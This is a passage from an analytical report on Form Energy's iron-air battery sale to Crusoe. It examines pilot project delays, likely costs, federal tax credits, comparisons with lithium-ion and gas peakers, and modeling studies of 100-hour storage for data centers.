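More evidence may exist, since EPRI planned to publish its own analysis of the first six cycles and cover the other four in a later report. Ferrell also writes that Form built its first grid-connected system in California in 2023 with a $30 million state grant, but gives no size or results. That grant was for a plant in Mendocino County that still had no construction contractor in 2025, so Ferrell either confused two projects or means a smaller test system that Form built separately.

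### What a year at Cambridge could show

Once the pilot is running, Great River Energy's meters could provide the first efficiency figure for a complete plant, including the inverter and all auxiliary equipment. The operator could also easily measure self-discharge by charging the batteries fully, leaving them idle for a month and checking how much energy was left.

Capacity fade will take longer to measure. In one year at McDowall's rate of 25 full cycles, the pilot would complete at most a twentieth of the 500 to 860 cycles that Critchley expects over a 20-year life. It may complete far fewer, because a utility has little reason to empty a 100-hour battery every two weeks. A rapid loss of capacity would show up in the first year, but a slow one could be hard to separate from the effects of temperature and measurement error.

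Even if none of the 490 modules failed in their first year, a standard statistical rule would still allow a true failure rate as high as about 0.6 percent a year. Across the 39,000 modules in Crusoe's order, that would be roughly 240 failures a year, or four to five a week, which a maintenance crew could probably handle. A fault common to every module, such as a seal that starts to leak in its fourth year, would be much worse, and a one-year record would not reveal it.

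Crusoe's order is 80 times larger than the Cambridge installation but would use the same chemistry, with more of the same cells in more of the same enclosures, possibly spread over several sites. The larger scale makes it harder to manufacture the modules consistently, supply them with water and air, and control thousands of enclosures together. Cambridge can test the basic design of the water, air and control systems, but a 10 MW plant would be better preparation.

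### Form's other utility projects

In October 2024, a presentation by Form Energy (2024) listed eight planned projects, several of them 10 MW plants, with dates from 2025 to 2028. The table below shows all of them except Cambridge. Where the table gives "2025 or 2026", the presentation gives both years for projects of that size.

| Project | Size | Promised date | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
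| Xcel, Becker, Minnesota | 10 MW / 1,000 MWh | End of 2025 | Still planned in February 2026; federal grant reportedly lost |
| Xcel, Pueblo, Colorado | 10 MW / 1,000 MWh | 2025 or 2026 | Still planned in February 2026; federal grant reportedly lost |
| Georgia Power | 15 MW / 1,500 MWh | 2026 | New date unclear |
| Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), Mendocino County, California | 5 MW / 500 MWh, now 1.5 MW / 150 MWh | 2025 or 2026 | State grant now runs to June 2029 |
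| Dominion, Virginia | 5 MW / 500 MWh | 2025 or 2026 | New date unclear |
| New York | 10 MW / 1,000 MWh | 2025 or 2026 | New date unclear |
| Lincoln, Maine area | 85 MW / 8,500 MWh | 2027–2028 | Federal support announced in 2024; current status unclear |

The Cambridge project was scheduled first and was still unfinished in October 2026, so almost certainly none of the others was operating by then. According to Utility Dive, Xcel told Minnesota's regulators in 2023 that the Becker plant would be running by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Fortune listed Xcel's projects among the smaller installations that Form had scheduled between then and 2028. The Georgia plant, which Energy-Storage.news had reported could come online "as early as 2026", was to follow both of Xcel's plants.

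The U.S. Department of Energy's *Long-Duration Energy Storage Demonstrations Program* (2024) lists up to $70 million in federal funding for Xcel's two plants. The department had awarded only $4.3 million of this, to cover half the cost of planning, permitting and design, and left the rest to later negotiations. *The Energy Storage Game Is Afoot*, a news digest from Energy Central, reports that Form lost $70 million in grants from the department. This is probably the same award, since the amounts match, although the recipient was Xcel.

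Losing the federal grant need not stop the projects. Minnesota's regulators approved the Becker plant before Xcel knew whether it would get the grant, and Xcel also had a conditional $10 million for each plant from Breakthrough Energy Catalyst, a private funder. But the regulators capped what Xcel could charge customers for cost overruns, so less outside money leaves less room for overruns. The public could also lose independent data on the plants' performance, which Argonne National Laboratory was to measure and validate as part of the federal project.

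The Maine plant, on the site of a former paper mill, was by far the largest of the seven. *Run by Rust* (Cuthrell, 2024) noted that it would be the world's largest long-duration battery plant by capacity. Its federal support came through a separate program for New England's transmission network. Form still had an interest in the state in April 2026, when its *Draft Request for Proposals for Energy Storage Projects* (2026) commented on Maine's plans to buy energy storage.

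California's project shrank by 70 percent. The California Energy Commission's *Backup Materials for Form Energy, Inc* (2025) includes an amendment that cut the state's grant from $30 million to $25 million and raised the matching contribution from $6 million to $25 million. The grant agreement also requires yearly public reports on the plant's operation, including how often it charges and discharges. Form may leave out confidential information, and it has already treated efficiency as confidential once.

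### What the delays mean for Crusoe

Form could still meet its 2027 date with Crusoe despite these delays, because that date is for the first delivery. Form had most recently promised to have the Cambridge plant running in 2025, and it delivered the first batteries there that year. The factory that held up the pilot now exists, and delivering a few enclosures to a Crusoe site as late as December 2027 would meet the published wording.

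Form's first installations suggest that Crusoe should allow plenty of time between delivery and use. The California agreement lists the work that remains after the equipment arrives: foundations and wiring, connecting the enclosures to the site's systems, registration with the grid operator, and tests of the parts and then of the whole system. Crusoe's business is building large electrical sites, so it may be faster than a utility at some of this. If its batteries serve only its own data centers, it might also avoid some of the grid operator's steps, but it can't speed up repairs to a design that Form is still changing.

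Form's newest utility deal has a slower schedule. The company announced a 10 MW project in Ireland in March 2026, the same month as the Crusoe agreement, and the National Association of Manufacturers says it should come online in 2029. That is about three years for a plant one-twelfth the size of Crusoe's order, though an overseas project may need longer for permits and a grid connection.

The late projects could also delay Crusoe's batteries. Without Maine, the other six on the list total 51.5 MW, equal to more than two-fifths of Crusoe's order. Form had planned to finish most of them by 2026, but they may now need batteries in 2027 and 2028, just as Crusoe's deliveries begin. Form has not published the contract terms that would determine which customer waits if production fell short.

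## What the batteries cost

Crusoe's 12 GWh would cost about $400 million at the price implied by reports about the Google project. Form and Crusoe have not disclosed the actual price, and Form declined to share its current costs with MIT Technology Review, according to *Media Monitor*. The available figures are one reported payment, Form's own target, an academic estimate and the budgets of two small pilots. They range from $20 to more than $300 per kilowatt-hour, partly because they measure different things.

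### The reported Google payment

Form will receive close to $1 billion for its part in the Google project, according to Blum (2026), in *Google is building a bevy of renewable energy in Minnesota*, who cites the technology news site The Information. Dividing that by the project's size gives a price per unit of energy and of power:

$1 billion ÷ 30 million kWh = $33 per kWh

$1 billion ÷ 300,000 kW = $3,333 per kW

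Crusoe's order is two-fifths as large, so at the same price per kilowatt-hour it would cost $400 million. The news report *Crusoe makes big battery buys for its data centers* contains a similar estimate, that the deal would bring Form hundreds of millions of dollars.

Other outlets, including Facilities Dive and Joule Post's *Long-Duration Energy Storage Costs* (2026), also give $33. But each figure comes from dividing the same reported payment by the same 30 GWh, so these reports don't make the payment any more certain.

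It is also unclear what the $33 covers. Facilities Dive calls it the all-in capital cost, while Blum reports only what Form will receive. Xcel may pay other companies for foundations, transformers and the grid connection. Each $10 per kWh spent on such work would add $120 million to the cost of Crusoe's order.

Crusoe may pay more per kWh than Google's project because its order is smaller and may go to several sites. It was also in a weak bargaining position, because Form had already sold out its production through 2028 when Crusoe reserved its batteries. But the price could be lower if Crusoe handles the installation itself, or if the contract ties the price to Form's costs, which should fall as the factory grows.

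The trade publication pv magazine USA suggests a much higher price for the Google batteries, about $2.3 billion, or $77 per kWh. It gets that figure by treating the $1 billion as Google's cost after tax benefits. The figure matches a 40 percent tax credit plus an immediate deduction of the remaining depreciable cost, which together would reduce the buyer's cost to 43 percent of the price.

That is probably a misreading. In Blum's account, the $1 billion is what Form receives, before any tax benefit to the buyer. Xcel will also include the batteries in its rate base, so Google would not normally claim the credit, and federal law generally denies regulated utilities the immediate deduction. pv magazine USA also adds a $45 manufacturing credit to reach $123, but the government pays that credit to Form, so it is not part of the buyer's cost.

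### Form's target and an outside estimate

Form has aimed for $20 per kWh since 2021. At that price, Crusoe's order would cost $240 million, or $2,000 per kW. Joule Post describes the target as a fully installed cost that Form hopes to reach by the end of the decade, but in 2021 The Information compared it with an estimate of what the battery would cost to make. A battery that costs $20 per kWh to make has to sell for more than that, and the buyer also has to pay for installation. Under either reading, the target is for a mature factory, so it is weak evidence of what batteries due in 2027 will cost.

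In 2021, Venkat Viswanathan, Shashank Sripad and Dilip Krishnamurthy of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that a generic iron-air battery would cost about $25 per kWh to make. Raw materials accounted for $4 of that, compared with $36 for the metals in a common nickel-based lithium-ion battery. The rest covered the pack, an oxygen compressor and filter, fire suppression and manufacturing.

The battery in the estimate ran for 150 hours, so it spread the cost of its power equipment over more energy than a 100-hour battery can. But fire suppression may cost less than the estimate assumes, because iron-air batteries don't burn. The estimate leaves out Form's profit and all costs after the battery leaves the factory, and it gives little indication of what a new factory with low output spends per battery. Still, it supports the claim that iron-air batteries could become very cheap, since the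 materials cost well under $20.

### What the pilots cost

Dominion Energy's pilot in Virginia has the only regulator-approved cost among these figures. In its *Final Order* (May 2024), the Virginia State Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, found $70.6 million reasonable for two batteries, one from Form (4.94 MW, 494 MWh) and a zinc battery from Eos Energy (4 MW, 16 MWh). Dividing the full sum by Form's 494 MWh gives $143 per kWh, which is too high for Form's battery because the sum also covers the zinc one.

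The order gives no separate price for either battery, but it gives the costs of two other small batteries that Dominion proposed at the same time. They were $6 million for 3.8 MWh and $14.4 million for 15 MWh, or about $1,580 and $960 per kWh. If the zinc battery cost as much per kWh, it would account for $15 million to $25 million of the total. That would leave $92 to $112 per kWh for Form's battery, about three times the Google figure.

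Dominion filed its estimate in 2023 and expected the pilot to start operating by late 2026, according to Utility Dive. The estimate therefore predates volume production in Weirton. A utility's project cost also normally includes construction and the grid connection, and a 5 MW plant spreads the cost of engineering and permits over few batteries.

The budget for Form's Mendocino County plant is higher still. California's grant and the matching contribution now total $50 million for 150 MWh, or $333 per kWh. Before the plant shrank, they totaled $36 million for 500 MWh, or $72 per kWh. Some of that money may pay for reporting and other work that a commercial buyer wouldn't need. Even so, the first estimate was probably far too low, since the budget rose by more than a third while the plant's capacity fell by 70 percent.

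| Evidence | Per kWh | Applied to 12 GWh | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form's target | $20 | $240 million | Fully installed, in Joule Post's account |
| Carnegie Mellon, 2021 | $25 | $300 million | Manufacturing only |
| Google project | $33 | $400 million | Payment to Form; installation unclear |
| Dominion pilot, without the zinc battery | $92–112 | $1.1–1.3 billion | Whole project, at small scale |
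| Mendocino County pilot | $333 | $4 billion | Grant and matching budget |

The Google figure deserves the most weight because it comes from a large commercial sale announced a month before Crusoe's. The pilot projects' costs are a poor guide to the price of a large order, but they give reason to doubt that $400 million would cover a finished plant. If that sum covers only the batteries, site work could plausibly bring Crusoe's total to $500 million or more.

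### The manufacturing credit

Two federal tax credits are relevant to the deal, one for making batteries and one for owning them. Section 45X of the tax code gives an American manufacturer $35 for each kWh of battery cells it makes and sells, and another $10 for each kWh of modules. Form makes both, so it could receive $45 per kWh, or $540 million on Crusoe's order.

At $45 per kWh, the government credit on Crusoe's 12 GWh would come to $540 million, more than the $400 million Crusoe might pay for the batteries. On the Google project the credit would come to $1.35 billion, also more than the reported price. With $33 from the customer and $45 from the government, Form would take in $78 per kWh, more than half of it from taxpayers. It could spend $70 per kWh making the batteries, sell them for $33 and still make a profit. The Google price is therefore weak evidence of Form's costs.

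The law limits the credit to 100 kWh of capacity per kilowatt of maximum output, exactly the ratio at which Form sells its batteries. The second California module delivered 306 kWh at about 2.8 kW, a ratio of 109 to 1. If 2.8 kW were its maximum output, only 280 kWh would earn the credit. Form would earn no more credit by extending the battery's duration to 150 hours, as it first planned for Great River Energy. A cell must also store at least 100 watt-hours per liter, which Form's appear to do, judging by the size of its modules.

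The full rate applies to batteries sold through 2029. The credit drops to 75 percent of that rate for sales in 2030, 50 percent in 2031 and 25 percent in 2032, then ends. If 3 GWh of Crusoe's order slipped from 2029 to 2031, Form would lose $67.5 million in credits. A company with no taxable profit can still use the credit by taking it as cash for up to five years or by selling it to another taxpayer.

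Congress added limits on foreign content in 2025. To earn the credit, a manufacturer must now show that a minimum share of its material costs comes from suppliers without ties to China or a few other countries. For batteries, the minimum is 60 percent for sales in 2026 and rises to 85 percent for sales from 2030 on. Iron and potassium hydroxide are easy to buy outside those countries, but Form has not published where it gets its air electrode materials.

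### The investment credit

The owner of a battery can claim a separate credit, under section 48E, worth 30 percent of the installed cost if the project meets federal wage and apprenticeship rules. The credit rises by 10 percentage points if the project has enough American content, and batteries from West Virginia should help it qualify. If Crusoe owns the batteries and pays $400 million, the credit would be worth $120 million to $160 million. Crusoe's net cost would then be $240 million to $280 million, or $20 to $23 per kWh.

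This credit lasts longer than the one for manufacturers. Under the statute, projects that begin construction by the end of 2033 get the full rate, those that begin in 2034 get three-quarters of it, and those that begin in 2035 get half. The US Energy Information Administration's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) gives these rates as 30, 23 and 15 percent. *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), from the investment bank Lazard, also gives 2033 as the last year of the full rate, but E3 (2026), an American energy consultancy, gives 2032. Crusoe's batteries would earn the full rate on any plausible schedule.

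Foreign-content rules also favor Form here. To qualify for the credit, a storage project that begins construction in 2026 must get at least 55 percent of its counted costs from permitted suppliers, rising to 75 percent from 2030. Battery cells make up about half the capital cost of a lithium-ion plant (Colthorpe, 2026, in *Lazard*), so a plant with Chinese cells can't qualify. Tariffs also make those cells more expensive. Lazard's estimated cost per megawatt-hour delivered for a 100 MW, four-hour lithium-ion plant without the credit rose from $115–254 in 2025 to $210–292 in 2026. With the credit, the 2026 estimate is $148–209.

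### Comparing iron-air with lithium-ion

Lithium-ion prices depend heavily on how much of the plant they include. The market research company BloombergNEF found in December 2026 that the average price of a rack of stationary batteries had risen 23 percent in a year, to $89 per kWh, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). North American buyers paid an average of $145 per kWh for battery packs of all kinds, including those for cars. Neither figure includes an inverter or installation. Tesla's Megapack 3, which comes with an inverter, cooling and controls, costs about $278 per kWh before installation.

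The fairest comparison is with complete systems. BloombergNEF's latest figures for these, from December 2025, are a US average of $219 per kWh and a global average of $110 for four-hour systems, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025). The US figure is probably a little low by now, since North American pack prices have risen 16 percent. At $33 per kWh, Form's batteries cost about a seventh of the US average and a third of the global one. Blum gives a lower ratio, writing that they cost about a tenth as much as lithium-ion.

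Christopher Rahn, a mechanical engineering professor at Penn State, told Facilities Dive that lithium-ion batteries can also run for 100 hours if the owner buys enough of them and discharges them slowly. Their cost per kilowatt rises with the number of hours the buyer needs. Form's battery provides 100 hours of storage whether or not the buyer needs that much, so its cost per kilowatt stays the same.

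The table shows the capital cost of one kilowatt, then the cost per kWh over the hours needed. It uses $219 per kWh for lithium-ion and $33 for iron-air, and excludes tax credits and fuel.

| | 4 hours | 12 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion | $876 per kW; $219 per kWh | $2,628 per kW; $219 per kWh | $21,900 per kW; $219 per kWh |
| Iron-air | $3,333 per kW; $833 per kWh | $3,333 per kW; $278 per kWh | $3,333 per kW; $33 per kWh |
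| Gas peaker, approximate | $1,000–2,500 per kW; $250–625 per kWh | $1,000–2,500 per kW; $83–208 per kWh | $1,000–2,500 per kW; $10–25 per kWh |

Lithium-ion is far cheaper at 4 hours and still ahead at 12. At 100 hours it costs more than six times as much as iron-air. The two cost the same at a duration given by:

break-even hours = 100 × (iron-air price per kWh ÷ lithium-ion price per kWh)

At $33 and $219 per kWh, the break-even point is about 15 hours. The formula assumes that lithium-ion costs the same per kWh at every duration, but longer-duration systems cost slightly less per kWh because the inverter's cost depends on power and is spread over more hours. BloombergNEF's global averages of $124 per kWh for two-hour systems and $110 for four-hour ones suggest a cost of about $96 per kWh plus $56 per kilowatt. With the same proportions at US prices, the break-even point would be about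 17 hours.

Credits can lower the break-even point. If Crusoe's iron-air batteries earned the 40 percent credit and a lithium-ion alternative with Chinese cells did not, iron-air would be cheaper for storage lasting more than about nine hours. If the alternative used American cells, both would earn the credit, and the break-even point would stay roughly where it is without credits, provided those cells cost no more than Chinese ones.

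### Comparing iron-air with gas

The gas figures in the table are rough. In 2021 The Information reported that a gas power system typically cost about $1,000 per kilowatt, but turbines have since become scarce and expensive, and E3 doesn't expect capital costs to fall this decade. Lazard cites quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants that would start up after 2028. A combined-cycle plant has a steam turbine that a peaker doesn't, so $2,500 is a cautious upper estimate for a peaker.

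By these numbers, 120 MW of peakers would cost Crusoe $120 million to $300 million, compared with $400 million for the batteries. Peakers can also run past 100 hours as long as fuel keeps arriving. The investment credit lowers the cost of iron-air to $2,000–2,333 per kilowatt, which is within the range for gas. Jaramillo's claim to Bloomberg that Form competes with natural gas on cost is therefore plausible, but at the Google price it depends on the credit and on today's high turbine prices.

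Lazard puts the cost of running an existing peaker plant, including fuel and maintenance, at $52 to $122 per megawatt-hour. At 40 percent efficiency, an iron-air battery matches that range when its charging electricity costs $21 to $49 per megawatt-hour. Lazard puts the cheapest new wind power at $37 per megawatt-hour without subsidies, or about $92 per megawatt-hour delivered by the battery after losses. Wind power that would otherwise go to waste could cost much less.

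Lazard also estimates the full cost of a new peaker's output at $144 to $276 per megawatt-hour. The comparable figure for an iron-air battery depends almost entirely on how often it runs. With the financing Lazard assumes for storage (80 percent equity at 12 percent and 20 percent debt at 8 percent) and a 20-year life, $3,333 per kilowatt comes to about $424 a year before taxes. At 25 full cycles a year, that is $170 per megawatt-hour, or $270 after adding electricity at $40. At five cycles a year, the total is nearly $950. A peaker's output also becomes much more expensive when the plant rarely runs, so cost per kilowatt is the more useful comparison for a plant held in reserve.

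### What the wasted electricity costs

Ferrell puts the round-trip efficiency of lithium-ion batteries at about 90 percent, compared with 40 percent for Form's. The extra electricity Crusoe would have to buy for each full cycle is:

12 GWh ÷ 0.40 − 12 GWh ÷ 0.90 = 30 − 13.3 = 16.7 GWh

At $40 per megawatt-hour, close to the price of the cheapest new wind and solar power, the extra electricity lost compared with lithium-ion costs about $670,000 per cycle. At 25 cycles a year, the maximum possible when charging at 120 MW, that would come to about $17 million annually. Using E3's assumption of 85 percent efficiency for lithium-ion would reduce the difference only slightly.

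Lithium-ion batteries with the same 12 GWh would cost $2.6 billion at the US average price, $2.2 billion more than iron-air. Under the same financing, that saving is worth about $283 million a year. Iron-air's lower efficiency would cancel the saving only at about 425 full cycles a year. Form's battery can't complete even a tenth as many at that charging rate, so its poor efficiency is a minor cost for a buyer that really needs 100 hours of storage.

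The saving shrinks at shorter durations because the buyer needs less lithium-ion capacity. The next table assumes 120 MW of output, electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, and the same lifespan and upkeep cost for both batteries.

| Hours needed | Lithium-ion cost | Annual saving with iron-air | Cycles a year that cancel the saving | Most cycles iron-air can complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $420 million | $3 million | 24 | 156 |
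| 24 | $631 million | $29 million | 183 | 104 |
| 48 | $1.26 billion | $110 million | 342 | 52 |
| 100 | $2.63 billion | $283 million | 425 | 25 |

At 16 hours of storage, the electricity wasted by cycling once every two weeks cancels the saving. At 24 hours, Form's battery can't cycle often enough to cancel it. If a buyer cycles the battery as often as possible, iron-air becomes cheaper at about 20 hours instead of 15. With electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour, that threshold would be 28 hours. A battery that stays full for most of the year, as Cavness described, would waste little electricity in cycling, but self-discharge could add back much of that cost.

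### Whether cheaper lithium-ion could close the gap

Form's price advantage has shrunk since the company was founded because lithium-ion batteries have become much cheaper. pv magazine USA argues that the market for storage beyond four hours, which newer chemistries were supposed to fill, is now full of competitively priced lithium-ion products. BloombergNEF (2025) found stationary battery packs selling for as little as $50 per kWh. That price excludes the inverter and installation, but it is close to the $33 per kWh that Form's customers may be paying now.

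The increase in 2026 may not last. Evelina Stoikou, BloombergNEF's head of battery supply chain research, expects prices to resume a more gradual decline (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). The price of lithium carbonate, a key raw material, has already fallen from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000. Tian Qingjun, an executive at the Chinese manufacturer Envision, estimates that this drop alone could cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15 percent (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*). Chinese taxes will offset some of the savings, since the export tax rebate on batteries ends in January 2027 and a consumption tax doubles to 4 percent that September.

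For complete four-hour systems in 2035, BloombergNEF forecast an average of $108 per kWh in the United States with Chinese batteries, and only $41 in China. The break-even formula shows how much each price would help lithium-ion:

| Lithium-ion system price | Break-even with iron-air at $33 | Break-even with iron-air at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $219 (US average, 2025) | 15 hours | 9 hours |
| $108 (US forecast, 2035) | 31 hours | 19 hours |
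| $41 (China forecast, 2035) | 81 hours | 49 hours |

If Form reaches its target by then, it will keep most of its advantage in the United States. If Form's price stays at $33, lithium-ion will take over much of the range between 15 and 31 hours. Form will also lose the manufacturing credit after 2032, so it has to cut its costs substantially just to hold its price. Iron-air would have almost no advantage over lithium-ion sold at Chinese prices, since lithium-ion also wastes much less electricity. Tariffs and the foreign-content rules currently keep most of that competition out of the American market.

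Jaramillo argues from duration more than from price. He told Blum that severe weather anywhere in the world tends to last four to five days, and that a project without 100-hour storage would have to build excess renewables and short-duration batteries to compensate. This rebuts the lithium-ion argument only for buyers that need most of the 100 hours. Lithium-ion systems would have to fall from $219 to $33 per kWh to match iron-air at $33 for a buyer that needs all 100 hours, but only to $139 for a buyer that needs 24.

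## What modeling studies say 100 hours of storage can do for a data center

At current prices, Form's battery is cheaper than lithium-ion only for a buyer that needs more than about 15 hours of storage. Whether Crusoe is such a buyer depends on how it uses the batteries. There are three main possibilities:

- **Grid shortages.** The data center runs on grid power and switches to the batteries in the few hours a year when the grid is short.
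- **Weather lulls.** The data center runs mainly on wind and solar power, and the batteries carry it through several still, dark days.
- **Gas backup.** Gas plants supply the data center, and the batteries take over when a turbine or the fuel supply fails.

Crusoe has publicly described only the first use for Form's batteries, while Jaramillo has made a case for all three.

### Covering the hours when the grid is short

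The main evidence on grid shortages comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues. It estimates how much new demand American grids could serve without new power plants if the new users cut their consumption when the grid is busiest. A user could do that by computing less, moving work elsewhere or switching to its own power supply, such as a battery.

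The authors used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in each region. Together these serve about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. For each one, the authors treated the highest summer and winter demand of those nine years as the most the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted everything above the seasonal limit as curtailment:

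curtailment rate = energy above the limit ÷ (new load × hours in the year)

Finally, they increased the new load until the average rate reached a chosen level. The last column below is approximate because it divides the hours by the average event length.

| Curtailment rate | New load US grids could add | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average event | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 50 |
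| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 84 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 146 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 411 |

The Texas grid, where Crusoe has most of its large campuses, could add 6.5 GW at the lowest rate and 14.7 GW at 1 percent. Crusoe alone has contracts for 4.9 GW, and other developers are competing for the same capacity.

The 85 hours are a total for the year, spread on average over about 50 short events. A four-hour battery could cover these events and recharge between them. Form's 100 hours are the length of a single discharge. Even so, Jaramillo told Latitude Media in October 2025 that the 85 hours fit perfectly with what Form's batteries offer, and a Form representative made much the same argument to Energy-Storage.news about the Google project.

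The events are also shallow. A rate of 0.25 percent equals 22 hours of full consumption a year, or an average cut of about 26 percent over 85 hours. A 100 MW building would need about 2,190 MWh a year from its batteries, or 44 MWh per event. A 100 MW, four-hour lithium-ion plant holds 400 MWh, enough for nine average events in a row or one 15-hour event at the average depth. It would cost about $88 million at the US average price, compared with $333 million for 100 MW of iron-air at the Google price.

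Iron-air's one advantage here is that a 100 MW system would rarely need to recharge during a difficult season, because it holds 10,000 MWh, more than four years' worth of the curtailed energy. But if a lithium-ion battery can recharge overnight, iron-air is an expensive way to avoid recharging.

The averages could hide a few long events, and a buyer would want to know the longest one in its region. A more serious limitation is that Norris and colleagues assumed each grid could always serve its past peak, so they did not simulate days when power plants fail or the wind drops. In February 2021, a winter storm disabled many Texas power plants, and the grid operator cut off millions of customers. Demand data record the electricity people received, so the hours with the worst shortage look like hours of reduced demand. Norris and colleagues also warn that the riskiest hours are shifting away from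 peak demand as grids add wind and solar power.

The study therefore doesn't support Jaramillo's argument, but it doesn't rule out a need for multi-day storage. It also leaves out transmission, so a data center could stay within the regional limit and still overload a local line. But the estimate may be too low in some regions, because grids keep reserves above their past peaks.

To benefit from flexibility, Crusoe also needs a utility that offers something in return, such as an earlier grid connection. Utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines in June 2026, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

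### How grid operators credit batteries

Firm capacity is power that a grid operator can count on when supply is short. How much of it a battery is credited with depends on how long shortages last. A 100 MW battery can deliver full power through a four-hour shortage whether it stores enough energy for four hours or 100. In a ten-hour shortage, the four-hour battery can average only 40 MW, and over three days, less than 6 MW. The 100-hour battery can still deliver 100 MW if it starts nearly full.

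The simplest rule credits a battery with the power it can sustain for four hours, so both batteries get the same credit. A more detailed method simulates the grid over many years of weather and equipment failures. Planners typically allow a shortage on one day in ten years. They add the battery to the simulated grid, then increase demand until the risk of a shortage returns to that level. The battery's credit is the extra demand the grid can serve divided by the battery's rated power.

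PJM, the largest American grid operator, uses this second method. For the year beginning in June 2026, it credited four-hour batteries at 50 percent of their power and ten-hour batteries at 72 percent. A 100-hour battery should earn more, though breakdowns and incomplete charging would keep it below 100 percent. If it earned 90 percent, the cost of each credited kilowatt would be:

four-hour lithium-ion: $876 ÷ 0.50 = $1,752

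100-hour iron-air: $3,333 ÷ 0.90 = $3,703

A buyer that wants only capacity credit would therefore still choose lithium-ion, even though half of its power doesn't count toward that credit. Iron-air would become cheaper if the credit for four-hour batteries fell below about 24 percent. That could happen, because each new short-duration battery trims the peak and leaves a longer, flatter shortage for the next one to cover.

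Texas has no capacity market, so Crusoe's campuses there would earn no such credit and could benefit only from lower power costs or better access to the grid. Minnesota's regional grid operator, MISO, has assessed the risk of shortages separately for each season since 2023, which should help a battery whose main value is in long winter shortages.

### What grid-planning models say about price

Two early studies did much to establish the price targets for multi-day storage. *Storage Requirements and Costs of Shaping Renewable Energy Toward Grid Decarbonization* (2019), by Micah Ziegler, Form co-founder Yet-Ming Chiang and others, used 20 years of wind and sunshine data from Arizona, Iowa, Massachusetts and Texas to simulate wind and solar plants with storage. In one case the plants had to supply constant power, which is close to what a data center needs.

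To supply that output competitively at all times, storage would have to cost about $20 per kWh or less. If other sources covered 5 percent of the hours, the target would rise to $150. Form's price of about $33 is above the first target but well below the second. Lithium-ion may also meet the $150 target before long, since BloombergNEF forecasts a US price of $108 in 2035. A site with a gas plant or a grid connection for its worst 18 days a year therefore has much less need for an especially cheap battery.

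Nestor Sepulveda and colleagues examined whole grids in *The Design Space for Long-Duration Energy Storage in Decarbonized Power Systems*, published in 2021. They varied the price and efficiency of storage and used a model to find the cheapest mix of storage, renewables and firm low-carbon plants, such as nuclear plants and gas plants with carbon capture. Storage had to cost $20 per kWh or less to cut electricity costs by at least 10 percent, and $1 per kWh or less to replace all the firm plants. The storage that helped most could run for more than 100 hours.

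Both studies priced a battery's energy capacity separately from its power equipment. Form's $33 covers both, so its comparable figure is somewhat lower. Even so, these results suggest that iron-air could reduce the cost of a clean grid, but that the grid would still rely heavily on other firm plants.

Sepulveda and colleagues found that discharge efficiency mattered most after the price of stored energy. A storage system that loses energy as it discharges has to be larger to deliver the same amount. Form sells its batteries by the energy they deliver, so its price already includes that loss, but the buyer still needs extra wind turbines or solar panels to charge them.

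In a 2024 study of a zero-emission grid in the western United States, Martin Staadecker and colleagues found that long-duration storage was most valuable in regions that get most of their power from wind. Storing energy from one season to the next was worthwhile only when storage cost less than $5 per kWh. Even if Form reaches its target of $20 per kWh, these results suggest its batteries would be better used to cover spells of bad weather than to move summer power to winter.

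These models assume limits on carbon emissions. Without such limits, the cheapest backup is often a gas plant, so the results apply less directly to Crusoe, which can burn gas where it can get permits.

More recent claims about multi-day storage are less detailed. The consultancy Open Energy Transition wrote in 2026 that modeling studies show multi-day storage reduces wasted renewable power and "flattens electricity prices", according to Energy-Storage.news' *Google* (2026). Norris and colleagues didn't price storage. Utilities' planning may provide better evidence, since Jaramillo told Latitude Media that utilities were considering storage of 100 hours or more in at least 12 resource plans around the country. Utilities may not select the storage they consider, though, and their models can differ greatly from a model of a single data center.

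### The Google project in Minnesota

Google's planned data center in Pine Island is the only one with a published design that includes Form's batteries. It is rated at 750 MW, according to Hale (2026), who interviewed Xcel's chief executive, Bob Frenzel. Google will pay for 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and Form's 300 MW, 30 GWh battery.

The batteries charge when wind and solar output exceeds demand and discharge when it falls short, as described by Spector, in *Gigantic Form Energy battery to power Google data center in Minnesota*. The sizes indicate how much of the work they can do. If the wind farms averaged 45 percent of their maximum output and the solar plants 20 percent, both assumptions, they would produce:

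1,400 MW × 0.45 + 200 MW × 0.20 = 670 MW on average

That is about 89 percent of the data center's consumption at full load, before any losses in the battery. In a complete lull, the battery could supply 300 MW for 100 hours, and Xcel's other plants would have to supply the remaining 450 MW, or 60 percent of the full load. A Crusoe campus without a utility like Xcel would need its own source for that power.

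Xcel gave Energy-Storage.news several reasons for choosing Form. Minnesota can have several cloudy days with very little wind in midwinter. The battery would offer similar benefits to a gas peaker without emissions or the wait for a turbine. The utility also knew the technology from its planned smaller projects and considered the capital cost viable. It wanted to evaluate how such batteries could complement gas peakers, which suggests that it sees the project partly as a test.

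In the Texas Panhandle, Google has chosen a different mix, pairing a data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas power, according to Patel (2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*).

#### Who pays

Google will pay for the new wind, solar and battery capacity through a Clean Energy Accelerator Charge. Kobor (2026), in *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals*, writes that it has the same structure as a tariff Google developed with the Nevada utility NV Energy. The charge is meant to add specific clean plants to a utility's system without passing their cost to other customers. It also covers $50 million for Capacity*Connect, a separate Xcel program. That program will place up to 200 MW of batteries on the local distribution grid, according to Fresh Energy's *Xcel Energy’s new “Capacity*Connect”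 program is a positive step* (2026).

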